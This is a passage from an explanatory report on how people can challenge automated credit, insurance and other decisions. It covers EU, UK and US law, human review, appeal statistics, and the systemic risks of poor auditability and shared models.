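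Testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might favour only white men, so changing only a Black woman's race or only her sex would not change the decision. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. A what-if question could show that he missed an interview because of a test score. He would still have to show that his illness had lowered the score and did not affect his work, which reports from earlier jobs could help prove. Someone who had not connected the illness with the test might never ask the question, but a case worker could suggest it.

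### What European law provides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. When a firm relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, that person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a broad view of what counts as a decision in credit scoring, which could weaken a bank's argument that an employee's involvement takes a refusal outside Article 22.

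In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, in a form clear enough for her to contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The company also had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had shown her.

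The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That is close to a counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider inadequate for a challenge. The disagreement matters less when the data is wrong, because the Court treated checking the data as part of a separate right to access it. If the decision overlooked facts, she can raise them under her right to express a view. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should also entitle people to know about predictive multiplicity, because the regulation calls on firms to minimise errors. This is a plausible reading, but the Court did not consider it.

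An authority or court decides how far trade secrecy limits this right. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally put secrecy first. A bank might therefore be allowed to keep the exact weights in its formula secret but still have to explain how a different income would have changed the result.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a deployer takes based on a high-risk system's output, so it also applies when an employee confirms the model's refusal. The person can obtain a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't give them a copy of their data or a right to submit new facts, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the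 same right.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that this summer's amendment left the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement to December 2027 covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

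### What American lenders have to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give applicants a statement of reasons for refusing credit. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the statement must give the specific, principal reasons and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender cannot write only that the applicant missed the cutoff.

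"Income too low for the amount requested" would be a specific enough reason for refusing a loan, but it doesn't give the income figure the lender used. If the lender's file wrongly lists $35,000, an applicant who earns $58,000 may suspect a mistake, but one who earns $38,000 probably won't. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it, but credit reports do not normally include income.

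The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which gave guidance on lenders' use of AI, told them not to pick a reason from the bureau's sample checklist unless it was the real one. An earlier circular covered complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025 along with 65 other documents, although the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders must still give accurate reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it.

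Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued a new circular in May 2026 confirming this duty for machine-learning models. The article is weak evidence that the bureau has changed its position, because Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools and its description of the new circular closely matches the withdrawn circular on complex algorithms.

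The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes. The main change removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. An applicant who can show that a model refuses far more people in Black neighbourhoods would therefore also need evidence of intent under the regulation. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the rule was continuing in August and that Illinois had enacted its own effects standard for credit decisions.

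The European and American rules cover the three kinds of evidence unevenly.

| Evidence | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models that disagree | Arguable, with no ruling that requires it | Not mentioned | Not included |
| Wrong data | A copy of her data and a right to correct it | Only if the error shows in the main elements | The factor but usually not the figure |
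| Overlooked facts | Which data the firm used, and a right to express a view | The main elements, with no right to add facts | The main factors, with no right to add facts |

### Whether disclosure helps people game the system

Deployers often object that people who know how a system works will manipulate it. Huang and Grote accept that this could happen, and add that privileged people are best placed to do it, so disclosure could worsen inequality. Someone might also reconstruct a firm's model by collecting enough answers to what-if questions.

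Huang and Grote's reply is only partial. One alternative is for independent institutions to test models for safety, much as regulators test medicines, but individuals would then have no part in challenging decisions about themselves. Huang and Grote leave open how much of a burden is justified to keep individuals involved.

How easily people can use an explanation to game a model depends on what the model measures. An applicant who learns that paying off a credit card would help, and does so, probably becomes a safer borrower, which is good for the bank. But if she learns that people who apply at noon score better than people who apply at 3 a.m., she can change when she applies without becoming any safer, and the model becomes less accurate. The risk is greatest in fraud detection, where a thief could use an explanation to learn which patterns to avoid.

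The evidence an applicant needs to challenge a refusal is often harder to exploit than advice about her next application. A challenge concerns the facts on the day of the refusal, and she has to prove them. Learning that the bank's file contains another woman's default, or that 35 of 100 models would have approved her, does not help her cheat. A counterfactual explanation is more useful for cheating because it shows which detail to change.

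What-if questions carry the same risk. A bank could reduce it by answering them only after a refusal, allowing each applicant perhaps ten, and asking for documents before changing a decision. Ten questions would usually be enough to check the effect of a wrong income figure, but an outside auditor with wider access to the model would have to search 1,023 combinations of characteristics for discrimination.

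## How a challenge is heard and a wrong put right

A loan applicant who can prove that the default in her file belongs to another woman still needs someone at the bank to look at the proof and approve the loan. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes modelling such reviews on administrative law, which people have long used to challenge officials' decisions. In Australia, a person usually asks the agency to review its own decision before going to an outside tribunal or a court. The tribunal can examine the facts and make a new decision, whereas a court checks only whether the agency acted lawfully and, if it did not, orders it to decide again. The loan applicant disputes a fact, so she needs a review like the tribunal's.

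### Notice and grounds

To challenge a refusal, a loan applicant has to know that the bank has refused her, that software played a part and how to object. Good practice for agencies in Australia is also to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before making it. A bank could do the same by writing, "We are about to refuse you because of a default in 2023. Is it yours?" Few lenders would volunteer to do this, because it would delay every refusal, including the ones nobody disputes.

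Notices often fail to reach people. Michigan's automated benefits system, for example, sent fraud accusations to online accounts that many claimants no longer checked. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 245 had not appealed a platform's decision. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply.

The applicant then has to say what was wrong. If the form only offers a menu of standard complaints, she may have no way to report that another person's default was recorded as hers. The bank may also treat her complaint as a new application and run it through the same model with the same wrong data.

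Colorado has drafted unusually detailed rules on these steps for private firms. Under the draft, which the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published in August, people could explain their objection, identify the information they dispute and attach evidence. The reviewer would then choose a kind of review that could change the result. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of the tenant's rule violations, but has no record that investigations cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

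A human review can be too narrow to catch an error in the data. For example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer need only check that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. If the score was low because of someone else's default, the reviewer would miss the error unless the customer had known to dispute the data.

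### Whether the decision waits

A decision can cause harm before anyone reviews it. A bank cannot sensibly lend the money while it considers a complaint, but it can keep the application open at the same interest rate. Pausing a decision helps more when it takes something away, such as a benefit payment, a lease or a driver's account. Colorado's August draft would pause the outcome "where possible" during a human review or while a firm corrects its data. The October version kept the pause for corrections, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

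Firms could read "where possible" very narrowly, and sometimes they would be right to. If a bank has frozen an account because a thief seems to be emptying it, lifting the freeze during the review would let the thief take the rest. Pausing the decision doesn't help a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation, because the patient needs an approval. In both cases, only a fast review helps.

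### A reviewer with the log and the power to reverse

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the law that the draft rules implement, requires reviewers to be trained, have the authority to change or override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. It would also protect reviewers from retaliation and bar automated decision software from assisting them.

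The power to reverse a decision is of little use without the means to check it. Houston's school district used a private company's statistical scores to judge its teachers and dismiss some of them. The company treated its methods as trade secrets, so the teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal court let them pursue a claim that this violated their right to due process. Similarly, a bank employee who can see only the score cannot find the misattributed default without the log entry that shows where the bank got it.

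Even a reviewer with the full log may have reasons not to reverse a decision. A manager might count reversals as a cost, or expect forty reviews a day. The August draft would have firms record who reviewed each case and when, what evidence they used, and why they decided as they did. An auditor could use these records to find reviews that lasted thirty seconds.

### A deadline and a reasoned answer

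Under the August draft, a firm would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review and reply. The seller of a house may well accept someone else's offer in that time. A deadline also needs a consequence, because if the applicant has nowhere else to go, the bank can let the date pass or reject every complaint on the last day. British banks have eight weeks to answer most complaints, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free outside body whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

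The answer should address the evidence the applicant sent. A specific reply, such as "We checked the court record and it gives a different date of birth", shows her that someone read her evidence, and an ombudsman or court can test it. The draft requires reasons specific to the evidence, which rules out replies that could go to anyone, such as "Our model considers many factors".

### Putting it right for her and for others

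If she wins, the bank should make the decision it would have made with the right data, on the terms available when she applied. It should also correct her file and tell the credit bureau. If she lost a deposit on a house because of the refusal, she might reasonably ask for compensation. The remedy fails if the bank only invites her to apply again, or if the bureau's next monthly update puts the other woman's default back in her file. Colorado's draft treats correcting the data and reconsidering the decision separately. A firm that reconsiders must repeat the decision with the corrected data and send the person the result.

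The same fault has probably affected other people. If the bank's software matches defaults to customers by name alone, the bank can search its logs for every refusal that relied on such a match, repeat those decisions with a stricter match, and contact anyone whose result changes, including people who never complained.

A firm that settles one complaint quietly avoids compensating others affected by the same error, so it has little reason to look for them unless someone requires it. British financial firms must look for recurring problems in the complaints they receive, and under regulatory guidance they should also consider customers who have not complained. Without this step, a successful challenge may change nothing for anyone else. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued after a tribunal had ruled against its method in several people's cases.

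### Disagreement over the term

In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI and asked for comments. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned it or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. Some submitters valued contestability in itself, even as a democratic right, while others saw it as a means to accountability, fairness or personal autonomy. Someone who values hearings only as a means could accept audits instead if the audits found more errors.

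The submissions also disagreed about what people should be able to challenge. The government had proposed letting them challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Microsoft wanted the principle to cover the whole AI system, and others wanted to add its design, its training data and its effects on groups. Victoria's information commissioner suggested extending the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

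Most submissions agreed that challenges to AI decisions should work much like challenges to human decisions, and many stressed review by a person. National Australia Bank warned that a human reviewer could introduce bias and might not decide the same case the same way twice. The submissions are poor evidence of what refused applicants want, because academics and companies wrote most of them.

### Four ways to design a right to contest

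The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban sort existing systems for contesting decisions into four archetypes, based on two distinctions. The law may set out the procedure in detailed rules or leave it to a broad standard, and it may provide only a procedure or also a substantive right that determines who should win.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
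| Detailed rules | US notice-and-takedown for copyright | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Broad standards | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" |

Under notice-and-takedown, a copyright owner tells a website that a video infringes their copyright, and the site removes it. If the uploader objects, the site restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The site follows each step without deciding who is right.

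The Fair Credit Billing Act lets a cardholder dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the statement. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act's definition of an error includes a charge for goods that the customer did not accept, so someone whose AI agent bought an unwanted shirt has grounds to use this procedure.

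The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine company to remove links from the results for their name, for example because the information is out of date. The company has to weigh their privacy against the public's interest, but the law gives little guidance on how. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is the least specific of the four, because it doesn't describe the review or define which decisions are wrong.

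Detailed procedures are easier to use and enforce, but also easier to abuse. For example, some people send false copyright notices to get rivals' material removed. Substantive rights are harder to write for lending than for card payments. No legislature is likely to give every applicant a right to a loan, but it could give applicants a right to a decision based on their own data and not someone else's.

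### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank could try to avoid the article by arguing that the credit agency only calculates a score, while the agency argues that only the bank decides.

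In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore helps people who apply to several banks that use the same agency. The court did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it.

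In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which firms may automate decisions. The proposal would also have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out an April 2026 compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But a recital, which guides interpretation, adopts the Commission's reading of "necessary". Lenders could then rely on the contract exception more easily, while applicants would keep their right to contest decisions. The compromise was a negotiating position among governments and did not change the law.

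### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has gone further in allowing automation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Firms can now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards apply when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Borrowers who are refused credit have lost little from the change, because lenders could already automate such decisions under the contract exception.

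California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business must generally either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or offer an appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn it. The rules cover only systems that decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they understand the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Many smaller businesses are exempt. The state's privacy law also excludes much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so many bank loans may fall outside the rules.

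Colorado's law also takes effect on 1 January, and applies to firms of any size if the software's output materially influenced the decision. The October draft would presume this whenever a person saw the output and reached the same result. Having an employee confirm a refusal would therefore not usually exempt it from the law, though it might in California. People can have wrong data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state adopted its final rules on 19 November, and a firm that declines a review as unreasonable must support that with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

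Enforcement is much weaker. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that the Act gives people no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. An applicant refused in January may therefore have a right to a review before anyone can enforce that right.

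| Law | When a person can use it | What they can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision, including a score that a lender draws on strongly | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest | No description of the review |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Similar safeguards, plus information about the decision | Firms can automate more decisions |
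| California's rules | A significant decision without human involvement, from January 2027 | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Many lenders and small firms fall outside |
| Colorado's Act | An adverse decision that software materially influenced, from January 2027 | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | No new right to sue |

### What the appeal figures show

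Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older and disabled Americans choose over the government's own. These insurers often require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get their approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal.

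Insurers reversed roughly 380,000 of the 470,000 denials that people appealed. About 3.6 million other denials stood without an appeal. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, a serious illness or a persistent doctor, so the 80% reversal rate may not apply to the denials nobody appealed. The reversals amount to 9% of all denials. The share that insurers should have reversed could be anywhere from that 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

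Even the 9% may overstate the number of mistakes. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only on appeal, so the insurer may have been right to refuse them at first. To find out how many unappealed denials were wrong, an auditor would need independent doctors to review a random sample of them with full records.

The figures also don't show how many denials software made or influenced, because insurers report totals for each contract, not how they reached each decision. A 2023 lawsuit accused UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care. It claimed an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the program did not make coverage decisions. Even if it did, the reversal rate among people who appealed would not be its error rate.

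Differences between insurers should be interpreted with the same caution. The share of successful appeals ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Centene may have wrongly denied more requests, asked for more paperwork or been more willing to reverse its decisions. The government's own Medicare plan requires authorisation for far fewer services, and only 28.7% of first appeals there succeeded in 2022.

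### Reviewers who defer to the software

A human review adds little if the reviewer trusts the computer more than the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but even they often went along with a bad suggestion.

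Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find that participants followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This is compatible with the radiologists' results, because they might have followed a senior colleague's wrong suggestion too. A bank that replaces the model's score with a manager's recommendation may therefore have the same problem. It would do better to have the reviewer read the applicant's evidence and form a view before seeing either.

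Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees had checked each case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for most of these drivers, the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the employees were qualified or had any real influence on the result, and nobody had spoken with the drivers. The court therefore treated those decisions as solely automated under Article 22.

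Even a successful challenge can leave someone out of work for years. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, but not to give the drivers their accounts back. Six months later, another Dutch court found that Uber had still not given two drivers enough information and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

Regulators need a way to tell a real review from a symbolic one. Colorado's August draft treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at an October hearing asked whether a review should be judged by the reviewer's independence and care or by whether the outcome changed. The outcome of one case is a poor test, since a careful reviewer will confirm a correct refusal. A better test is to add refusals with known errors to reviewers' ordinary work without telling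 them. If a bank plants 50 refusals based on defaults wrongly attributed to the applicant and its reviewers catch only three, its reviews are not working.

### Cost and AI-written appeals

Businesses object that human review is expensive. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost firms, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The complaint about the missing estimate is fair. In the Australian consultation, Adobe said that internal reviews are a greater burden for small businesses.

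Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit is meant to deal with this. Under the August draft, a firm would weigh the cost of a review against the harm to the person, whether the harm is reversible, and the firm's size. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. This test is sensible for a single case, but a decision that does little harm to each person may still deserve a review if the same fault has affected thousands of people.

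Language models may soon make appeals much more common. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health already help American patients write them. If patients appealed half of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials instead of 11.5%, insurers would have about 2 million appeals a year. At half an hour each, these would require roughly 570 full-time reviewers, compared with 130 at the current appeal rate. Plans with 33 million members could afford that, but a small lender might struggle, and one submission in Australia warned that "a flurry of objections" could block decisions.

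Many of the extra appeals written with AI would be justified, since people who now give up for lack of time or confidence would have help. But a model can also invent facts or turn a weak complaint into ten persuasive pages. A bank could ask for a short form and documents instead of a letter, and check the documents at their source. It could also group appeals by the alleged fault and answer 300 of them with one investigation into name matching. Using AI to write the rejections too would be even cheaper, but no person would be there to notice when both the appeal and the rejection were wrong.

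Charging people to appeal would reduce the number of appeals but would also deter people with little money. The Financial Ombudsman Service instead charges the firm, which in 2025 paid £650 for each case after the third in a year, whoever won. This gives firms a reason to settle good complaints early, though it may also lead them to pay off weak ones. Since April 2025 the service has also charged law firms and claims companies that bring many cases. It refunds most of that fee if the customer wins. A similar charge could apply to companies that mass-produce appeals with AI.

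### Challenging a decision together

Most people will never appeal, even if the procedure is free and the decision letter is well written. Several submitters in Australia therefore asked for class actions, in which one case decides many people's claims. They argued that an AI system often harms people as a group and a shared case costs each person less. Refused applicants can also compare their log entries and may find that the same figure was wrong in all of them.

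EU law already lets organisations bring some challenges on people's behalf. Under the GDPR, a person can have a non-profit organisation complain or sue for them, and EU countries may let such organisations act without anyone's request. A 2020 directive also lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, ask courts to stop a practice and order compensation for the people it harmed. An association could use it against a credit agency that recorded defaults against the wrong people, without first identifying each of them.

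A collective case works best when everyone suffered from the same fault. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because it sought the same compensation for each of them without proof of what each had lost. Lending cases could meet the same obstacle, since one applicant may have lost a house and another only a store card. A court could rule once, for everyone, that matching applicants to default records by name is unlawful, order the bank to repeat the affected decisions, and leave individual losses to a simpler claims process. An applicant whose employer went bankrupt would still need her own hearing, because the facts of her case are particular to her.

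## How weak auditability could become a systemic risk

When software attaches defaults to the wrong people's credit files, the first people harmed are the applicants whom banks refuse. Gondauri and Batiashvili suggest that decisions nobody can audit may also endanger the wider economy. They define coordination friction as the total cost of choosing an economic action, carrying it out, checking it and correcting it. This total is the sum of ten costs, some of them old, such as searching and bargaining, and others that come with automation, such as model errors and gaps in the audit evidence. A firm can lower the old costs while raising the new ones. In their example, an AI credit process handles applications faster and reduces the lender's administrative costs, but it excludes people for reasons nobody can see, and the risk to institutions grows.

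A lender may have good reason to accept that exchange. Suppose automation cuts the cost of handling an application from $60 to $10, and poor logs add an average of $15 per application in disputes the lender loses. The lender still saves $35. If the poor logs also cost applicants and other firms $50, which doesn't appear in the lender's accounts, society is $15 worse off.

Gondauri and Batiashvili do not test the claim. Their statistics cover AI adoption and investment, industrial robots, data centres' electricity use and labour market forecasts, and they acknowledge that none of these measures auditability. To measure it, they would want data from individual industries on how complete logs are, whether people can appeal and what auditors can see. Their claim is a hypothesis, and testing it requires an account of how an unauditable decision could stop a market from working.

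### Harm to many people and harm to the system

Suppose 300 lenders each make an unrelated mistake and wrongly refuse ten applicants. The 3,000 harms are separate, and most of these people can borrow elsewhere. If a fault at one scoring company instead leads all 300 lenders to refuse the same 3,000 people, the harms are correlated and those people cannot borrow at all, though the lenders still serve everyone else. The market breaks down only if it stops providing credit more widely, for example because investors no longer trust any lender's scores and stop funding loans even to people with accurate files.

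The EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) uses "systemic risk" in this last sense, to mean a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the single market and the real economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares this definition with others from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. It derives four criteria: how much of the system the harm reaches, whether it exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether it spreads in ways nobody can fully predict.

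The case of the 3,000 people whom every lender refuses only partly meets these criteria. Some may lose a house for good, but the total harm is roughly the sum of 3,000 individual harms. Hacker and colleagues define systemic risk more broadly and would include large-scale discrimination if it undermined institutions such as lending. Their definition draws attention to serious wrongs, but it also makes systemic risk much easier to establish, because a widely used biased model could qualify even if every bank remained sound.

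The EU's AI Act uses the term in yet another sense, tying systemic risk to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A small credit model would fall far below that threshold even if every lender in a country relied on it. Hacker and colleagues object that this definition is based on the properties of single models, whereas finance researchers have long studied how institutions affect each other.

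### The steps in between

An argument from poor records to a failing market needs at least five steps, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A fault lasts longer because nobody can reconstruct the decisions it affected | Firms with poor logs take longer than similar firms to find the same planted fault |
| Firms that share a model or data repeat the fault | Several lenders give the same applicants the same wrong answer |
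| Supervisors miss the combined exposure | Supervisors cannot list the lenders that depend on a given model |
| Nobody accepts the loss, and insurers withdraw | Disputes drag on, and cover costs more or disappears where records are poor |
| Confidence falls | Lending shrinks even to people the fault did not affect, and shrinks most where nobody can check decisions |

The full argument depends on all five steps happening. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 17% of the time. The 70% is arbitrary, but it illustrates how a chain of individually plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. The early steps can do serious harm even if the later ones never happen.

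### How long a fault can last

Suppose a fault makes a bank's software refuse qualified applicants. Each wronged applicant complains with probability c, and each complaint exposes the fault with probability r. A wrong refusal then exposes the fault with probability cr, and the expected number of wrong refusals up to discovery is

E = 1/(cr)

If 5% of wronged applicants complain and good logs let staff recognise the fault in 40% of complaints, it takes an average of E = 1/(0.05 × 0.4) = 50 wrong refusals for staff to recognise the fault. If poor logs cut the recognition rate, r, to 1%, E rises to 2,000. The fault has a one in twenty chance of continuing beyond about 150 wrong refusals with good logs and about 6,000 with poor ones.

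The formula assumes that c and r stay constant, that complaints are independent of each other, that only complaints can expose the fault, and that the bank corrects it at once. The last assumption matters a great deal for fast software. If the software makes 100 wrong refusals a day and the bank takes 30 days to investigate the complaint that exposes the fault, another 3,000 people are wrongly refused in that time. The expected total is then about 3,050 with good logs and 5,000 with poor ones, so slow investigations can remove most of the benefit of good logs.

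Routine checks make the bank less dependent on complaints. If it also reviews one refusal in 100, and its reviewers recognise the fault half the time, the expected number with poor logs falls from 2,000 to about 180. But the reviewers use the same logs, so poor logs would probably lower their success rate too.

The formula is of little use for the errors most likely to ruin a bank, which are wrongly approved loans. Borrowers have no reason to complain about being approved, so c is close to zero and a right to challenge doesn't help. The bank may learn of the fault only when borrowers default years later. Records that outsiders can test might expose it earlier, for example by showing that the model accepted thousands of income figures without a source. Auditability therefore matters more than contestability for the stability of banks.

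### When three lenders share a model

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 2% of qualified applicants, and every applicant tries all three. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly refuse a given qualified applicant is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. If they all use one model and give it the same data, they wrongly refuse the same 2%, or 20,000 in a million.

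Both cases produce 60,000 wrong refusals per million applicants. With independent errors, these refusals fall on about 58,800 people, nearly all of whom can get a loan from another lender. With the shared model, they fall on 20,000 people, who are each refused three times and get no loan.

Real lenders fall between these extremes, because even those with different models often use the same credit files. If just 1% of each lender's wrong refusals had a shared cause, all three lenders would wrongly refuse the same 208 or so people in a million, instead of 8. Using three different models won't protect an applicant if they all rely on a credit file that wrongly lists another woman's default as hers.

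A shared model can also be easier to correct. If three lenders use separate models, and each model has a fault that is found after 50 wrong refusals, there are 150 wrong refusals in total. If they share one model, a fault could be found after 50 wrong refusals across all three lenders, and the supplier could then correct it for everyone. The lenders get this benefit, which is the main safety advantage of sharing a model, only if the one that receives the decisive complaint traces the fault to the supplier and the supplier tells the other two. If that lender only overrides the score for its own applicant, the others will go on making the same mistake.

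### What studies of shared models have found

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the first formal treatment. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm would choose better with a shared algorithm than with its own recruiters, so both adopt it. Yet under some conditions, both would have hired better people on average if neither had. Once one firm has hired the algorithm's top-ranked applicant, the other can choose better with a separate assessment that makes different errors than with the same ranking.

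The two firms could log every decision and still hire worse people, so this result doesn't depend on poor records. The result also concerns the quality of their choices, and both firms keep hiring.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) divides how often several systems all fail the same person by how often this would happen if their failures were independent. For the three lenders above, that ratio would be 20,000 to 8, or 2,500. The researchers found that training systems on the same data reliably concentrated failures on the same people. Building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

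Using different models may not prevent lenders from making similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Lenders that each choose the best model they can find might therefore make much the same errors.

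The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same people and rejected the other 75%. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figures do not measure wrongful exclusion.

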